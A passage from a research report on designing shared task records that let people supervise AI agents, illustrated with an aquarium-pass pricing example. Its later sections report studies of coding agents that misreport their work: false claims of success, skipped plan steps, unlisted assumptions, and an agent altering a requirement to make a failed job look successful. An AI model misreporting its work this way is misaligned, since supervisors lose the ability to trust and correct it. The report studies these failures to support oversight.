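| Of teamwork | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The evidence supports both agreement and accuracy as predictors of team performance, but doesn't show which is better. Accuracy looks like the better predictor for the task until the analysis allows for the teams coming from three battalions with different trainers and assessors. When Lim and Klein did this and entered both measures together, agreement was the stronger predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.32 against 0.19. In the 65-study review, agreement correlated with performance at 0.30 and accuracy at 0.34, a gap well within the margin of error.

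Contrary to expectation, accuracy made no detectable difference to how much agreement helped. This doesn't show that agreeing on a wrong model is as good as agreeing on a right one, because the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Lim and Klein note that such interactions are hard to detect. The 2005 experiment did find an interaction, with the best results in teams that shared a high-quality model of teamwork.

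Hardly any team in the study can have shared a thoroughly wrong model, so the results provide little evidence about what happens to such teams. On average, members had only 20% of their links in common, and even a team two standard deviations above average had only about 28%. Teams whose members agreed more also tended to have more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.57 for models of the task.

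The performance ratings may also have favoured teams that agreed, since such teams can work quickly whether or not they are right. The top score for efficiency went to a team that "gets things done in the shortest time possible".

### Knowledge or interaction

In 2013, Nancy Cooke and colleagues proposed the rival view that team cognition lies in the members' interaction rather than in matching knowledge. On this view, averaging what separate people know at one moment leaves out the interaction that makes them a team. A crew might hold quite different models and still do well because its members ask the right question at the right time.

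*Team coordination dynamics* shows how one might study this. The researchers observed three-person crews operating uncrewed aircraft over two sessions, developed a measure of how coordination fluctuates from moment to moment, and examined how it changed with team familiarity. The measure is based on what the crew does, so nobody has to rate concepts.

Defenders of the knowledge view can reply that matching models explain variation in team performance that measures of interaction do not. In the 65-study review, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that team process and cohesion together explained 11.6% of the variation in performance, and that adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. In the 2017 update by Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, it raised the figure from 12% to 17%.

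This reply is only partly convincing. The studies in those reviews mostly summarised a team's process in overall scores, which can miss the timing central to Cooke's approach. The team cognition in the regression also included transactive memory, so the extra variation can't be attributed to matching models alone.

The two views may be compatible. *Shared mental models as moderators of team process-performance relationships* describes teams that planned a construction project on a computer. Good teamwork generally improved performance, and it helped more in teams whose models of teamwork were more alike. If shared knowledge helps by making interaction more effective, teams that rarely interact should gain less from it. That would explain why Niler and colleagues found a weaker link in dispersed teams.

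### Coordinating and checking

Supervisors need to notice when another person's work is wrong, and these studies seldom measure that separately. The reviews include monitoring and stepping in for a teammate in their measure of team process, but combine them with planning and coordination. A correlation of 0.22 with process therefore can't show whether teams with matching models catch more mistakes, and there is reason to think they could catch fewer.

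Suppose two scouts must each work out which of two bridges is the target, and each is right 80% of the time. If the second scout copies the first instead of reasoning independently, they agree more often, but each is still right 80% of the time.

| How often the second scout copies the first | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Half the time | 72% | 16% | 12% |
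| Always | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Copying helps when the scouts must meet at the right bridge without talking. They succeed 64% of the time when they reason independently and 80% of the time when their views always match. The theory of shared mental models was meant to explain this kind of coordination.

Now the second scout checks the first. Whenever they disagree, they radio headquarters, which knows the right bridge, so they go to the wrong one only if both scouts are wrong. This happens 4% of the time if the second scout reasons independently, but 20% of the time if the second scout always copies the first, which is no better than having no checker.

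The example makes disagreement look more useful than it often is, because it assumes that the scouts always notice it and that someone can settle it. In practice a checker may stay silent or give way to a confident colleague. Disagreement also adds work, since the independent scouts have to call headquarters about a third of the time. But whatever the numbers, a checker is useful to the extent that their errors differ from those of the person being checked.

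A similar principle applies when people pool estimates. The researcher Ike Silver told Knowledge at Wharton that the errors in a group's independent answers tend to cancel out, and that accuracy can suffer once people discuss them. Discussion can also help by bringing out facts that only one person knew, but it does harm when people come to share each other's errors.

### What carries over to a supervisor

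A supervisor is like the second scout with the radio. Helping the supervisor and the agent agree may make the work smoother, but the supervisor will catch more errors only if it also makes the supervisor more accurate. For example, a supervisor who learns from the record that Washington residents have their own prices can more easily notice that the agent ignored those prices. But a supervisor who adopts the agent's guess of $20 for a child's ticket will find it harder to question that guess.

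The value of agreement depends on the entry. Some entries describe what the supervisor wants, such as whether the aquarium family would rather know its saving at weekend or average prices. The family's intention determines the right answer to these, so an agent that comes to agree with the family also becomes more accurate. For a fact such as the price of the child's ticket, agreement between the agent and the family isn't evidence that they are right unless one of them has checked.

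The correlation of 0.33 is therefore a poor predictor of how a shared record will affect oversight. It may also overstate how much the record will smooth cooperation. In human teams, the correlation was 0.28 when there was a clear line of authority and 0.22 when members worked at different times, and both conditions usually apply to a supervisor and an agent. The comparison is loose, because those teams were all human and the 0.22 figure is based on six results.

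The research also suggests that knowing one's teammates matters at least as much as knowing the task. In the 2017 update, performance correlated at 0.36 with shared knowledge of the team and at 0.30 with shared knowledge of the task, though the difference is small. Knowing that an agent tends to estimate missing prices also gives a supervisor a reason to check a price, which sharing the agent's belief about that price does not.

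## Deciding what the agent should show

A supervisor who relies on the record can catch an error only if some entry exposes it, so a designer can choose entries by asking which errors each would expose. The table below adds two entries to the five introduced earlier: information the agent looked for and didn't find, and options it passed over.

| Entry | Error it can reveal | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
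| Goal | The agent is doing a different job | The right job done badly |
| Requirements | The agent dropped or broke a condition | A condition that nobody listed |
| State | Unfinished work | A finished step with a wrong value in it |
| Plan | A missing or pointless step, before the agent takes it | A sensible step that goes wrong |
| Assumptions | A choice the supervisor would have made differently | A choice the agent didn't notice making |
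| Information not found | A gap that the agent filled with a guess | A wrong figure that the agent found and believed |
| Options not taken | A better source or method that the agent passed over | An option the agent never came across |

Assumptions are the hardest entry to get right, because an agent may make one without identifying it as an assumption. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that their agent consistently treated the user as a non-resident at the Seattle Aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, but as a resident at the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page. The agent seems to have taken whichever price was easiest to reach. A designer could reduce this problem by having the agent answer the same questions about every price, such as who qualifies for it and on what date.

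The last two entries cover what is absent from the result. In another of the study's tasks, the agent had to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. In most of the failed attempts, it didn't look through the appetizer section, although the heading was visible. A supervisor could check each recipe on the agent's list and find nothing wrong without learning that the list was incomplete. A note that the agent hadn't opened the appetizer section would have revealed the omission.

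### Three ways to specify the contents

Research on military robots offers one way to organise these entries. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divide what an operator needs to know about an agent into three levels:

- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
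- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, with the chance of success and the uncertainty of the forecast.

The levels follow Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, then comprehend them, then project what will happen next, with each stage building on the one before. Chen and colleagues, however, treat their levels as separable, and suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. That shortcut would be risky for the aquarium family, because "Buy the passes and save $60" gives the action and the outcome but omits the reasoning that connects them, which contains the mistakes.

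Level 3 adds how an entry affects the result, which the list of entries above doesn't show. A supervisor who reads "child's ticket estimated at $20" can't easily tell whether the estimate matters. The agent can help by adding that each $5 increase in the real price raises the saving by $20.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives an example of what level 2 can expose. An agent reports that it planned around three constraints, and the operator knows from other information that one of them is unimportant. Without the list, the operator might not realise that a better plan exists. The paper also extends the model so that information flows both ways. For instance, a robotic mule that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers displayed its interpretation of what they were doing. An agent that works for a family could similarly display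 its assumptions about what the family wants and where they live.

These levels name kinds of information but leave the format open. Researchers in human–robot teaming have also written such contents in formal logic, so that a program can reason with them. Their notation has statements for what each team member can do, believes and intends, for roles and obligations, and for the equipment that a task needs. It can also express a habit, for example:

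TendsTo(agent, estimate the price, no price found)

Gervits, Thurston and colleagues, in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, implemented a computational framework of this general kind to improve the performance of human–robot teams. For oversight, the main benefit is that a program can look for contradictions. If one entry puts the family in Seattle and another uses the non-resident price, the program can flag the conflict before anyone reads the record. But someone has to define the statements for each kind of task, and the program can't reason about anything they leave out.

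Rules that help a team coordinate may also be wrong for oversight. In a rescue team, each member can reasonably believe whatever a teammate reports. But if the agent reports that it used the aquarium's own prices, and the program stores this as a shared fact, the supervisor no longer has a reason to check it. The record should keep it as the agent's claim until something else confirms it.

A third approach starts from what partners must have in mind to count as acting together. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, set this out in a formal theory called SharedPlans. A group has a collaborative plan for an action if:

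- the members mutually believe in a recipe for it, which may be incomplete (each believes in it, believes that the others do, and so on);
- each member intends that the group carry out the action and that the others succeed in their parts;
- individuals or subgroups have plans for the parts.

A recipe for an action α consists of smaller actions β and constraints ρ, written R<sub>α</sub> = {β<sub>i</sub>, ρ<sub>j</sub>}. For the aquarium request, the smaller actions include finding the prices and adding them up, and the constraints include counting four visits. The constraints are close to what this report calls requirements.

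In Grosz and Kraus's main example, a couple, Kate and Dan, make dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna and they make the dessert together. Both must know how they will make the dessert. Neither needs the full details of the other's dish, but they have to notice if they both need the same pan at the same time. This suggests that a record can leave out how the agent moves around the website, but must show the family which day's price it chose, because that choice can clash with their own plans.

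Handing a job to an agent may not be collaboration in this sense. The theory also covers contracting work out, as when Kate pays someone to change the oil in her car. Her plan then contains the steps of hiring someone instead of the steps of changing the oil. A user who types a request and leaves the agent to do the work has done something similar, and a shared record shows some of the steps missing from the user's plan.

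Grosz and Kraus intended SharedPlans as a specification for people who design agents, not as a program to run directly. A group can meet all of the theory's conditions and still have a bad recipe, so a record for oversight also needs evidence.

### Steps or results

A designer can arrange the same material by process, following the agent's steps, or by outcome, covering each requirement in turn. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built both versions for the aquarium request. The process version was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The outcome version, called a specification, had a checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions.

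People often judge work by comparing it with how they would have done it, and a process display lets them do so. One participant caught an error because the agent's steps didn't include checking whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. The same participant pointed out that an early mistake shows that everything after it is unreliable, which is harder to see when the display breaks up the order of events.

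In a process display, a sensible series of steps can hide a step that went wrong. "Find the prices, multiply by four, subtract the passes" is a good plan for the aquarium request, but the display would show the same steps whether the child's price was right or invented.

An outcome display puts the invented price next to the condition it fails to meet. It also stays short, because the number of requirements depends mostly on the request. The aquarium checklist needs about five lines whether the agent took twenty steps or two hundred. However, some participants found the specification disjointed and went back to the full log to understand what had happened. A check mark also looks equally certain whether the agent checked the requirement thoroughly or barely looked.

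The better default is probably to list outcomes first and link each one to the steps behind it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues settled on this arrangement after a small trial in which people caught more wrong answers with the specification than with the flowchart. If the way the agent works matters in itself, the designer can add a requirement about the steps to the checklist, such as "Compare the prices but don't buy anything."

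### Detail and links to evidence

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* describes work by Jens Rasmussen suggesting that people who run complicated systems manage detail by keeping several models of the same system at different levels of abstraction and using whichever has enough information for the task. A record can follow the same pattern, with the answer at the top, the requirements and assumptions below it, and the evidence one click further down.

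More detail is not always better. Chen and colleagues expect an operator's workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen, though a display can offset some of that increase by doing calculations for the operator. Detail that is hard to interpret can also lead to worse decisions. In one experiment, people chose worse routes when they were also shown the age of a hazard report.

One way to decide how finely to divide a requirement is to ask whether its parts could have different results. For example, "Uses the aquarium's current prices" covers the passes, the adult ticket and the child's ticket. If the agent found only the price of the passes on the aquarium's site, marking the whole requirement as either met or unmet would mislead the supervisor.

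In the final interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built, clicking on a requirement or assumption takes the reader to the relevant part of the log and to a screenshot with the important area highlighted. Another link opens the website itself, which is especially valuable because the log holds only the agent's account and a screenshot shows only the part of the page that the agent captured. In the earlier test of the displays, several participants distrusted facts that came from AI-generated search summaries or from the titles of search results. Labeling such sources would help.

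Some participants in that test didn't open every screenshot when an item had several, so the decisive one should come first. The order of the assumptions matters for the same reason, and one participant suggested sorting them by importance. Another participant observed that citations lead the reader along the agent's own path, which makes it harder to think of other sources. The entry for options not taken partly remedies this.

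### When an assumption justifies an interruption

Participants in the first study liked it when the agent asked clarifying questions. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that a question about every decision would be too much, and they leave the threshold to future work. A simple rule is to compare the cost of a question with the expected cost of only listing the assumption. The agent should ask if

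p × m × L > c,

where p is the probability that the assumption is wrong, m is the probability that the supervisor misses it in the list, L is the loss if nobody corrects it, and c is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose the aquarium family plans to go on cheaper days, and the agent has assumed that they live outside Washington. On the earlier figures, passes then cost the same as day tickets for non-residents and $40 more for residents. If the family hears that the costs are equal, they may well buy the passes for convenience, and they lose $40 if they are residents. If p and m are both 50%, listing the assumption costs them 0.5 × 0.5 × $40 = $10 on average, so a question that takes $2 worth of their time is clearly worthwhile.

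Now suppose the family plans to go on ordinary days. The passes save $80 for non-residents and $40 for residents, so the family should buy them either way. A wrong assumption about residency makes the reported saving wrong by $40. Unless the family needs the exact figure, L is close to zero and the agent only needs to note its assumption in the record. The agent should ask about the days first, because the answer determines whether it also needs to ask about residency.

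The rule is equivalent to p > c / (m × L). In the first case, the agent should ask when the chance of being wrong is above 10%. A clearer list that reduced the supervisor's chance of missing the assumption from 50% to 10% would raise the threshold to 50%, so better lists can reduce interruptions. With the original list, the threshold would also rise to 50% if the interruption cost $10, perhaps because the agent had to sit idle until someone woke up.

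Two participants wanted the agent to ask its questions together, and a simple calculation supports this. One assumption with an expected loss of $1 doesn't justify an interruption that costs $2, but three such assumptions together do if the extra questions take little time to answer.

The rule leaves out the work that must be redone when the supervisor spots a mistake late, which is a reason to ask questions early in long runs. It also applies only to things the supervisor knows or can decide, so it doesn't cover the price of a child's ticket.

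The hardest number to obtain is p. An agent may estimate it badly, and it has no estimate for an assumption it hasn't noticed. Developers could instead estimate p from how often past users changed each kind of assumption. For actions that nobody can undo, L may be so large that the estimate of p hardly matters. Magentic-UI asks for approval before any such action.

### A sample record

The record below describes an invented run of the aquarium request, with invented prices. The agent found the pass price on the aquarium's site, but it took the adult ticket price from a reseller and estimated the child ticket price.

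**Answer:** The passes save $60 a year, but two of the prices behind this figure are unconfirmed.

**Goal:** Find what the family would save in a year with annual passes instead of day tickets.

| Requirement | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count all four people | Met | Two adult tickets and one child's ticket; the two-year-old enters free (aquarium's visitor page) |
| Count four visits | Met | 4 × $90 = $360 |
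| Use the aquarium's pass price | Met | $300 in total (aquarium's membership page) |
| Use the aquarium's adult day price | Contradicted | $35, from a reseller's page |
| Use the aquarium's child day price | Unknown | No price found; estimate of $20 used |

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Every visit costs the same as on an ordinary day | With adult tickets at $25, the passes lose $20 |
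| The family lives outside Washington | With $5 off each adult ticket, the passes save only $20 |
| A child's ticket costs $20 | Each extra $5 on the ticket adds $20 to the saving |

| Other entries | |
|---|---|
| State | Calculation finished; adult and child prices unconfirmed |
| Plan | Ask which days the family will visit, then replace both prices |
| Looked for and not found | Child's day price, on the reseller's page and on the aquarium's ticket page, which shows prices only after the visitor picks a date |
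| Options not taken | Picking a date on the ticket page; using an average or weekend price |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use the same three marks in their final interface, shown as a green check, a red cross and a yellow question mark. Their earlier display left the box unchecked both when the agent had failed to find something and when it had got something wrong. The difference matters because the supervisor has to respond differently to each case. Here the adult price needs a new source, while the child's price needs a further search.

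A family from Tacoma could correct this record in a few seconds because the line about residency shows both the mistake and its effect. The record would be less helpful if the aquarium also sold a cheaper family ticket that the agent hadn't found. If the agent had mistakenly recorded the reseller's page as the aquarium's, the family would see a misleading "Met" beside the fourth requirement.

### Building a causal model together

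The sample record treats the assumptions one at a time, although their effects combine. If the family lives in Washington and goes on cheaper days, the passes cost $60 more than day tickets, which the table doesn't show. A causal model would make the combined effect easier to see, with arrows from the day and residency to the adult price, and from there to the total cost of the day tickets and the saving.

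*Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (Jain and Khurana, 2026) proposes that a person and an agent build such a model together and keep revising it, along with a model of their goals. In an imaginary example, a physics teacher has a student who draws correct diagrams for Newton's third law but explains it wrongly. The agent suggests that the wording may be confusing the student. The teacher and the agent test this and update their views of the student, and the result goes into a lasting model that either can inspect and edit.

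Jain and Khurana sketch what an agent trained for this might maximise:

J ≈ E[Σ γ<sup>t</sup> r<sub>t</sub>] − λ<sub>W</sub> E[d<sub>W</sub>] − λ<sub>G</sub> E[d<sub>G</sub>]

The first term is the expected task reward, with later rewards discounted by γ. The other two penalise differences between the person's and the agent's causal models (d<sub>W</sub>) and between their goals (d<sub>G</sub>), with each penalty weighted by its own λ. An agent could reduce d<sub>W</sub> by adopting the person's mistake or by persuading the person to adopt its own, and only the task reward gives it an incentive to be accurate. Jain and Khurana want the agent to challenge beliefs that the evidence contradicts, and they list the risk of manipulation as an open question.

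The evidence for the proposal is indirect. Jain and Khurana cite earlier work in which building causal structure together improved trust and decisions, but they present a research agenda and report no experiment. A model that grows over months may be worth the effort for a teacher who sees the same students every week. For the aquarium family, drawing the graph might take longer than looking up the prices. Adding a line to the record with the combined effect of cheaper days and the resident discount would provide much of the benefit.

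## Letting the supervisor correct the representation and keeping it current

A family from Tacoma can spot the wrong residence in the sample record, but this only helps if the agent then replaces the adult price and recalculates the saving. The supervisor's edits to the record must therefore change what the agent does. Someone also has to keep the record accurate as the work progresses and the family's plans change.

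### Co-planning in Magentic-UI

In co-planning, a person and an agent agree on a plan before the agent acts, and may revise it together later. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, explain how this works in the browser system from the aquarium study:

1. The user types a request. If it seems unclear, the system's lead agent asks a question.
2. The lead agent writes a plan. Each step has a title, an instruction and the name of the helper agent that will do it, such as one that browses the web or one that writes code.
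3. The user edits the steps directly, asks for changes in a message, or has the system write a new plan. Nothing runs until the user accepts the plan.
4. The agents carry out the steps while a progress bar counts the finished ones. The user can pause them, change later steps or take over the browser.
5. As the work goes on, the lead agent keeps assessing whether the plan still works. If it doesn't, the lead agent drafts a new one for the user to approve.

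The user and the agents work from the same text, so an edit to a step is also an instruction. An agent may still depart from a plan the user accepted. Mozannar and colleagues chose plain-language steps because people can read and edit them easily. A plan written as a Python program could express more, but users would find it harder to follow.

They expect co-planning to clear up ambiguous requests and let users add what they know. For example, an agent buying a charger for a Surface laptop might plan to search Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. The aquarium family could add "use Saturday prices" to the step that looks up the tickets.

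But a plan lists only steps, so a supervisor who accepts it hasn't agreed to the assumptions the agent will make while carrying it out.

### Changing the plan during the work

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets people switch between planning and doing. It puts the plan inside the document where a researcher keeps project notes, and the researcher assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. The design borrows from computational notebooks, in which a programmer runs one piece of code and looks at the result before deciding what to run next. A researcher can correct the output of one step, for instance by adding papers the agent missed, before the next step uses it.

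With Cocoa, the aquarium family could take over the step "find the child's price", enter $25 after a phone call, and have the agent rerun only the calculation.

In a lab study with 16 researchers, participants could steer the agent better with Cocoa than with a strong chat-based alternative, and found it about as easy to use. Seven researchers then used Cocoa in their own work for a week. But being able to steer an agent helps only if people notice that it is going the wrong way, and experiments with flawed plans suggest that they often don't.

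### Do people repair flawed plans?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights, in a simulated environment. The language model GPT-3.5 had written a plan for each task, three of them flawed and three sound. The study split participants into four groups, depending on whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the agent's actions as it carried the plan out.

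The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. The ranges below cover the two groups that could edit.

| Task | Original plan | Average after the chance to edit |
|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

Editing improved one flawed plan, made another worse and made no significant difference to the third, and it made all three sound plans worse. The currency plan put both trades into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step. As a result, nobody who had to use the original plan got the right result, compared with about 12% of those who could edit it. For the alarm, the success rate was 92% without editing and 79% with it.

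If every flawed plan were like the currency plan and every sound plan like the alarm plan, editing would raise the overall success rate only when more than about 54% of plans were flawed. Current models probably produce a much smaller share of flawed plans. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three models write 200 plans each. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software couldn't read, while the newer GPT-5-mini produced five faulty plans.

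Participants in the 2025 experiment also said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. In the groups that couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the flawed plans. Their judgements were right about half the time, the same as if they had trusted every plan. The groups that could edit did no better. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suspect that the plans were convincing because they were clearly organised and covered most of what the task required.

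Participants couldn't return to the plan once the agent had started. One suggested a cycle of planning, testing, observing and planning again, which is close to what He, Kim and colleagues tested. In their study, thirteen people from an industry research lab, all of whom used language models at least daily, answered eight questions each, such as how far apart two basketball players were born. Each question came with a starting plan, shown as a diagram of linked steps, that could contain errors. Participants could run a step, look at its result and edit the plan at any point.

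Each participant used two versions of the system. The basic version accepted comments on the whole plan and manual edits to single steps. The advanced version also accepted comments on a selected part of the plan and could merge or split steps automatically. Participants got 37 of 52 final answers right (71.2%) with the basic version and 33 of 52 (63.5%) with the advanced one. A gap of four answers is weak evidence that the extra tools did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

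These success rates look more encouraging than the result for the currency plan. But both versions allowed editing, so the experiment can't show how many answers would have been right if the starting plans had run unchanged. Many participants also examined intermediate results at first, but as they tired, they checked less and began to accept plausible ones.

The best reason to involve the supervisor may be that they have private knowledge the agent lacks, but neither experiment tested this, because participants worked on tasks that somebody else had written. A family knows where it lives and when it plans to visit, and can supply those facts without debugging anything. As sound plans become more common, supervisors' attention is probably better used for supplying such facts than for rewriting steps.

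### How a record goes out of date

A record can become wrong even if nobody edits it. Suppose the family reuses its aquarium record a year later, when the children are six and three. The record still lists free entry for the younger child, which was correct when the agent wrote it. If the aquarium charges $25 for a three-year-old, four visits now cost $100 more than the record's total. Magentic-UI lets users save a plan and run it again, which is convenient for repeated jobs but can cause this kind of error.

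Lindley and colleagues studied how shared records lose touch with the work in three settings during 2026.

One was a small scientific team that analysed biological data. The researchers interviewed four members and observed five working sessions. The team kept its notes, specifications and data definitions in a shared repository. Before an analysis, an agent asked structured questions one at a time, which the team called a question loop and often answered as a group. The question that drew three different answers from three colleagues came up in one of these loops. The loops made members state choices they might otherwise have made silently, and settle them together. However, much of the discussion behind such decisions never reached the repository. The repository also didn't highlight changes, and members didn't necessarily check it for updates.

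The second setting was a machine-learning research team, and seven of its members took part. The team set objectives every quarter and planned its work in two-week cycles. People who thought they shared an objective had slightly different ideas about priorities and what would count as success, and they often didn't find out until the next meeting. Agents widened these differences by producing more work than any one person could follow.

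The third was the researchers' own repository, which held their goals, specifications and meeting transcripts. Agents consulted the goal files first, but the researchers often didn't update these files when they changed their minds in meetings or while editing drafts. Their newer intentions were somewhere in 186 meeting transcripts, or in agent conversations that were never added to the repository. An agent could therefore follow a written goal exactly and do work the researchers no longer wanted.

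Lindley and colleagues use these cases to distinguish a representation from its current status. A goal file is a representation, and its text may last for years. Its status is whether people should still act on it, which can change while the text stays the same. Their example is a file stating the purpose of a meeting with an engineer. The file was current when an agent used it to outline the presentation, and became historical soon after the meeting.

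Later work can also uphold or supersede a plan, and some team members may accept a plan that others oppose, so status can differ from person to person. For example, one parent may consider the adult ticket price verified because it came from a website, while the other wants to see it on the aquarium's own page.

Lindley and colleagues suggest concentrating on "consequential moments" rather than trying to resolve every difference. These occur when someone is about to act on an entry whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. Examples include handing a job to someone else and returning to it after a break.

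The cases show convincingly that records and intentions diverge over time, but not that labelling an entry's status prevents this, because the researchers used the cases to develop the framework and have not tested it on new work. The studies were also small, and in one of them the researchers studied their own habits.

### Does a standing record help the agent?

Programmers already maintain a kind of shared record for coding agents. This context file, often called AGENTS.md, describes how a software project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

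In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether context files help coding agents. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 tasks from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written context files. The agents worked without a context file and with a model-generated one. On the less-known projects, they also worked with the developers' own files.

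| Context file | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, popular projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Generated, less-known projects | −2% | +23% |
| Developers' own, less-known projects | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The agents did pay attention to the files, using a particular installation tool 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But general overviews of the project didn't help them find the relevant code sooner.

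In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) later ran two newer agents on up to 17 tasks each, for 288 evaluated runs, and again found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit, since it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. Khatri also examined runs that had nearly succeeded and concluded that the agents had lacked skill rather than facts that a context file could supply.

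These results don't settle whether a record helps a human reader. Both experiments measured whether the agent's code passed its tests, and neither had a person read the record and try to tell when the code was wrong. The less-known projects contained over 3,000 files on average. An agent can search that many files itself, so a summary may add little, but a supervisor with ten minutes may have only the summary to rely on.

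A record of intentions also had little to add to these tasks. For the less-known projects, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each task description to be detailed and precise, which removed the kind of gaps found throughout the aquarium request. In addition, a context file describes the project before the run, while a shared task representation also includes what the agent assumed during the run.

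The extra cost is small if the record helps a person at all. For one of the agents, the developers' files raised the average cost of a task from $1.15 to $1.30. The extra 15 cents equals the cost of nine seconds of a supervisor's time at $60 an hour, though it excludes the time people spend writing and updating the file.

An agent that reliably follows a context file will probably follow an outdated line in it too, which makes that upkeep important. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that the agent needs and can't find elsewhere. Short records are also easier to keep current. If each entry has a 2% chance of going out of date in a given week, independently of the others, a record with ten entries has an 18% chance of containing a stale one after a week, and a record with forty has a 55% chance.

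### Who updates the record, and when

These findings suggest a procedure that still needs testing. The agent should update the state, the plan and the evidence, because it is present at every step and the supervisor isn't. The supervisor should have the final say over the goal, the requirements and any assumption about what they want. The agent can propose changes to these, but the changes should take effect only when the supervisor accepts them. Otherwise the agent could make a failed job look successful by changing a requirement from "four visits" to "two visits".

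| Event | What the agent does | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| The run is about to start | Drafts the record and asks what only the supervisor can answer | Corrects the draft and accepts it |
| A step ends | Updates the state and links to the evidence | Nothing |
| The agent fills a gap | Adds the assumption and its effect on the result | Answers if the agent asks |
| The plan has to change | Shows the old and new steps and gives the reason | Approves any change that affects the goal or a requirement |
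| The supervisor wants something different | Drafts the new entry and flags everything that depends on it | Confirms the wording |
| Someone is about to take over the job, return to it or do something irreversible | Lists what has changed since the last confirmation | Reconfirms the entries that the next step relies on |
| The job ends | Marks the record as historical | Reconfirms it before using it again |

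The fifth row deals with the problem in the researchers' own repository, where new intentions came up in conversation but were never added to the goal files. The agent can help by proposing a new entry whenever a message seems to contradict an old one.

A correction to one entry often affects others, so the agent has to decide how much to rewrite. He, Kim and colleagues tested this by giving a model damaged plans for maths problems and instructions for repairing them. When the model rewrote the whole plan, 84% of the final answers were right. When it rewrote only the damaged part, 55% were right if it saw just that part, and 66% if it also saw the rest of the plan. But rewriting the whole plan sometimes changed steps that nobody had asked the model to change. One participant in the user study compared this process to "rolling a dice", and another wanted to see what had changed after each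 revision.

It therefore seems best to let the agent revise whatever depends on the correction, and to show every change next to the old value. If the family in the sample record says that it lives in Tacoma, and residents get $5 off each adult ticket, the changes would look like this:

| Entry | Before | Now | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residence | Outside Washington | Tacoma | Confirmed by the family, Tuesday 10:40 |
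| Adult day ticket | $35 | $30 | Reseller's price less the discount; aquarium's price still to find |
| Day tickets, four visits | $360 | $320 | Recalculated; child's price still a guess |
| Saving from the passes | $60 | $20 | Recalculated from two unconfirmed prices |

The status column matters because a recent change can make an entry look more reliable than it is. The family has confirmed its address but not the $30.

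When reconfirming the record, the agent should ask about particular entries, with questions such as "Which days will you go?", because a tired supervisor can easily say yes to "Is the record still correct?" without thinking. If several people share the job, each should answer before seeing the others' answers. Two parents may find that one is thinking of Saturdays and the other of cheaper weekdays, which could decide whether the passes are worth buying.

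Such questions should be rare, since people check less carefully as a session goes on. The aquarium request takes minutes, so the family probably only needs to accept the first draft and look over the changed entries at the end. The whole procedure is more necessary for a project that lasts months and involves several people and agents.

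## Checking that the representation matches what the agent did

The agent writes most of the record, so an entry such as "$35, aquarium's website" is a claim by the same agent the supervisor is checking. To tell whether the agent opened the website, the supervisor needs evidence other than the agent's own account.

Coding agents often misreport their work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the logs of the work they described. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence, and 57 reports had three or more such claims. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.

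A false entry can also hinder an agent that continues the work. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, undid the change, and had a model continue the task. The model finished the whole task in 45% of runs when the history listed the change as failed, but in 28% when it still listed the change as successful.

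A record can fail to match the agent's work in at least four ways.

| Failure | Aquarium example |
|---|---|
| The agent departs from its stated plan | The plan includes looking up the child's price, but the agent skips that step |
| It reports success it did not achieve | It marks every price as the aquarium's own, but one came from a reseller |
| It leaves out an assumption it relied on | It uses a weekday price for all four visits and doesn't list this |
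| It does not express what its internal states encode | Its internal activity separates residents from non-residents, but its answer ignores the difference |

### Plans that agents don't follow

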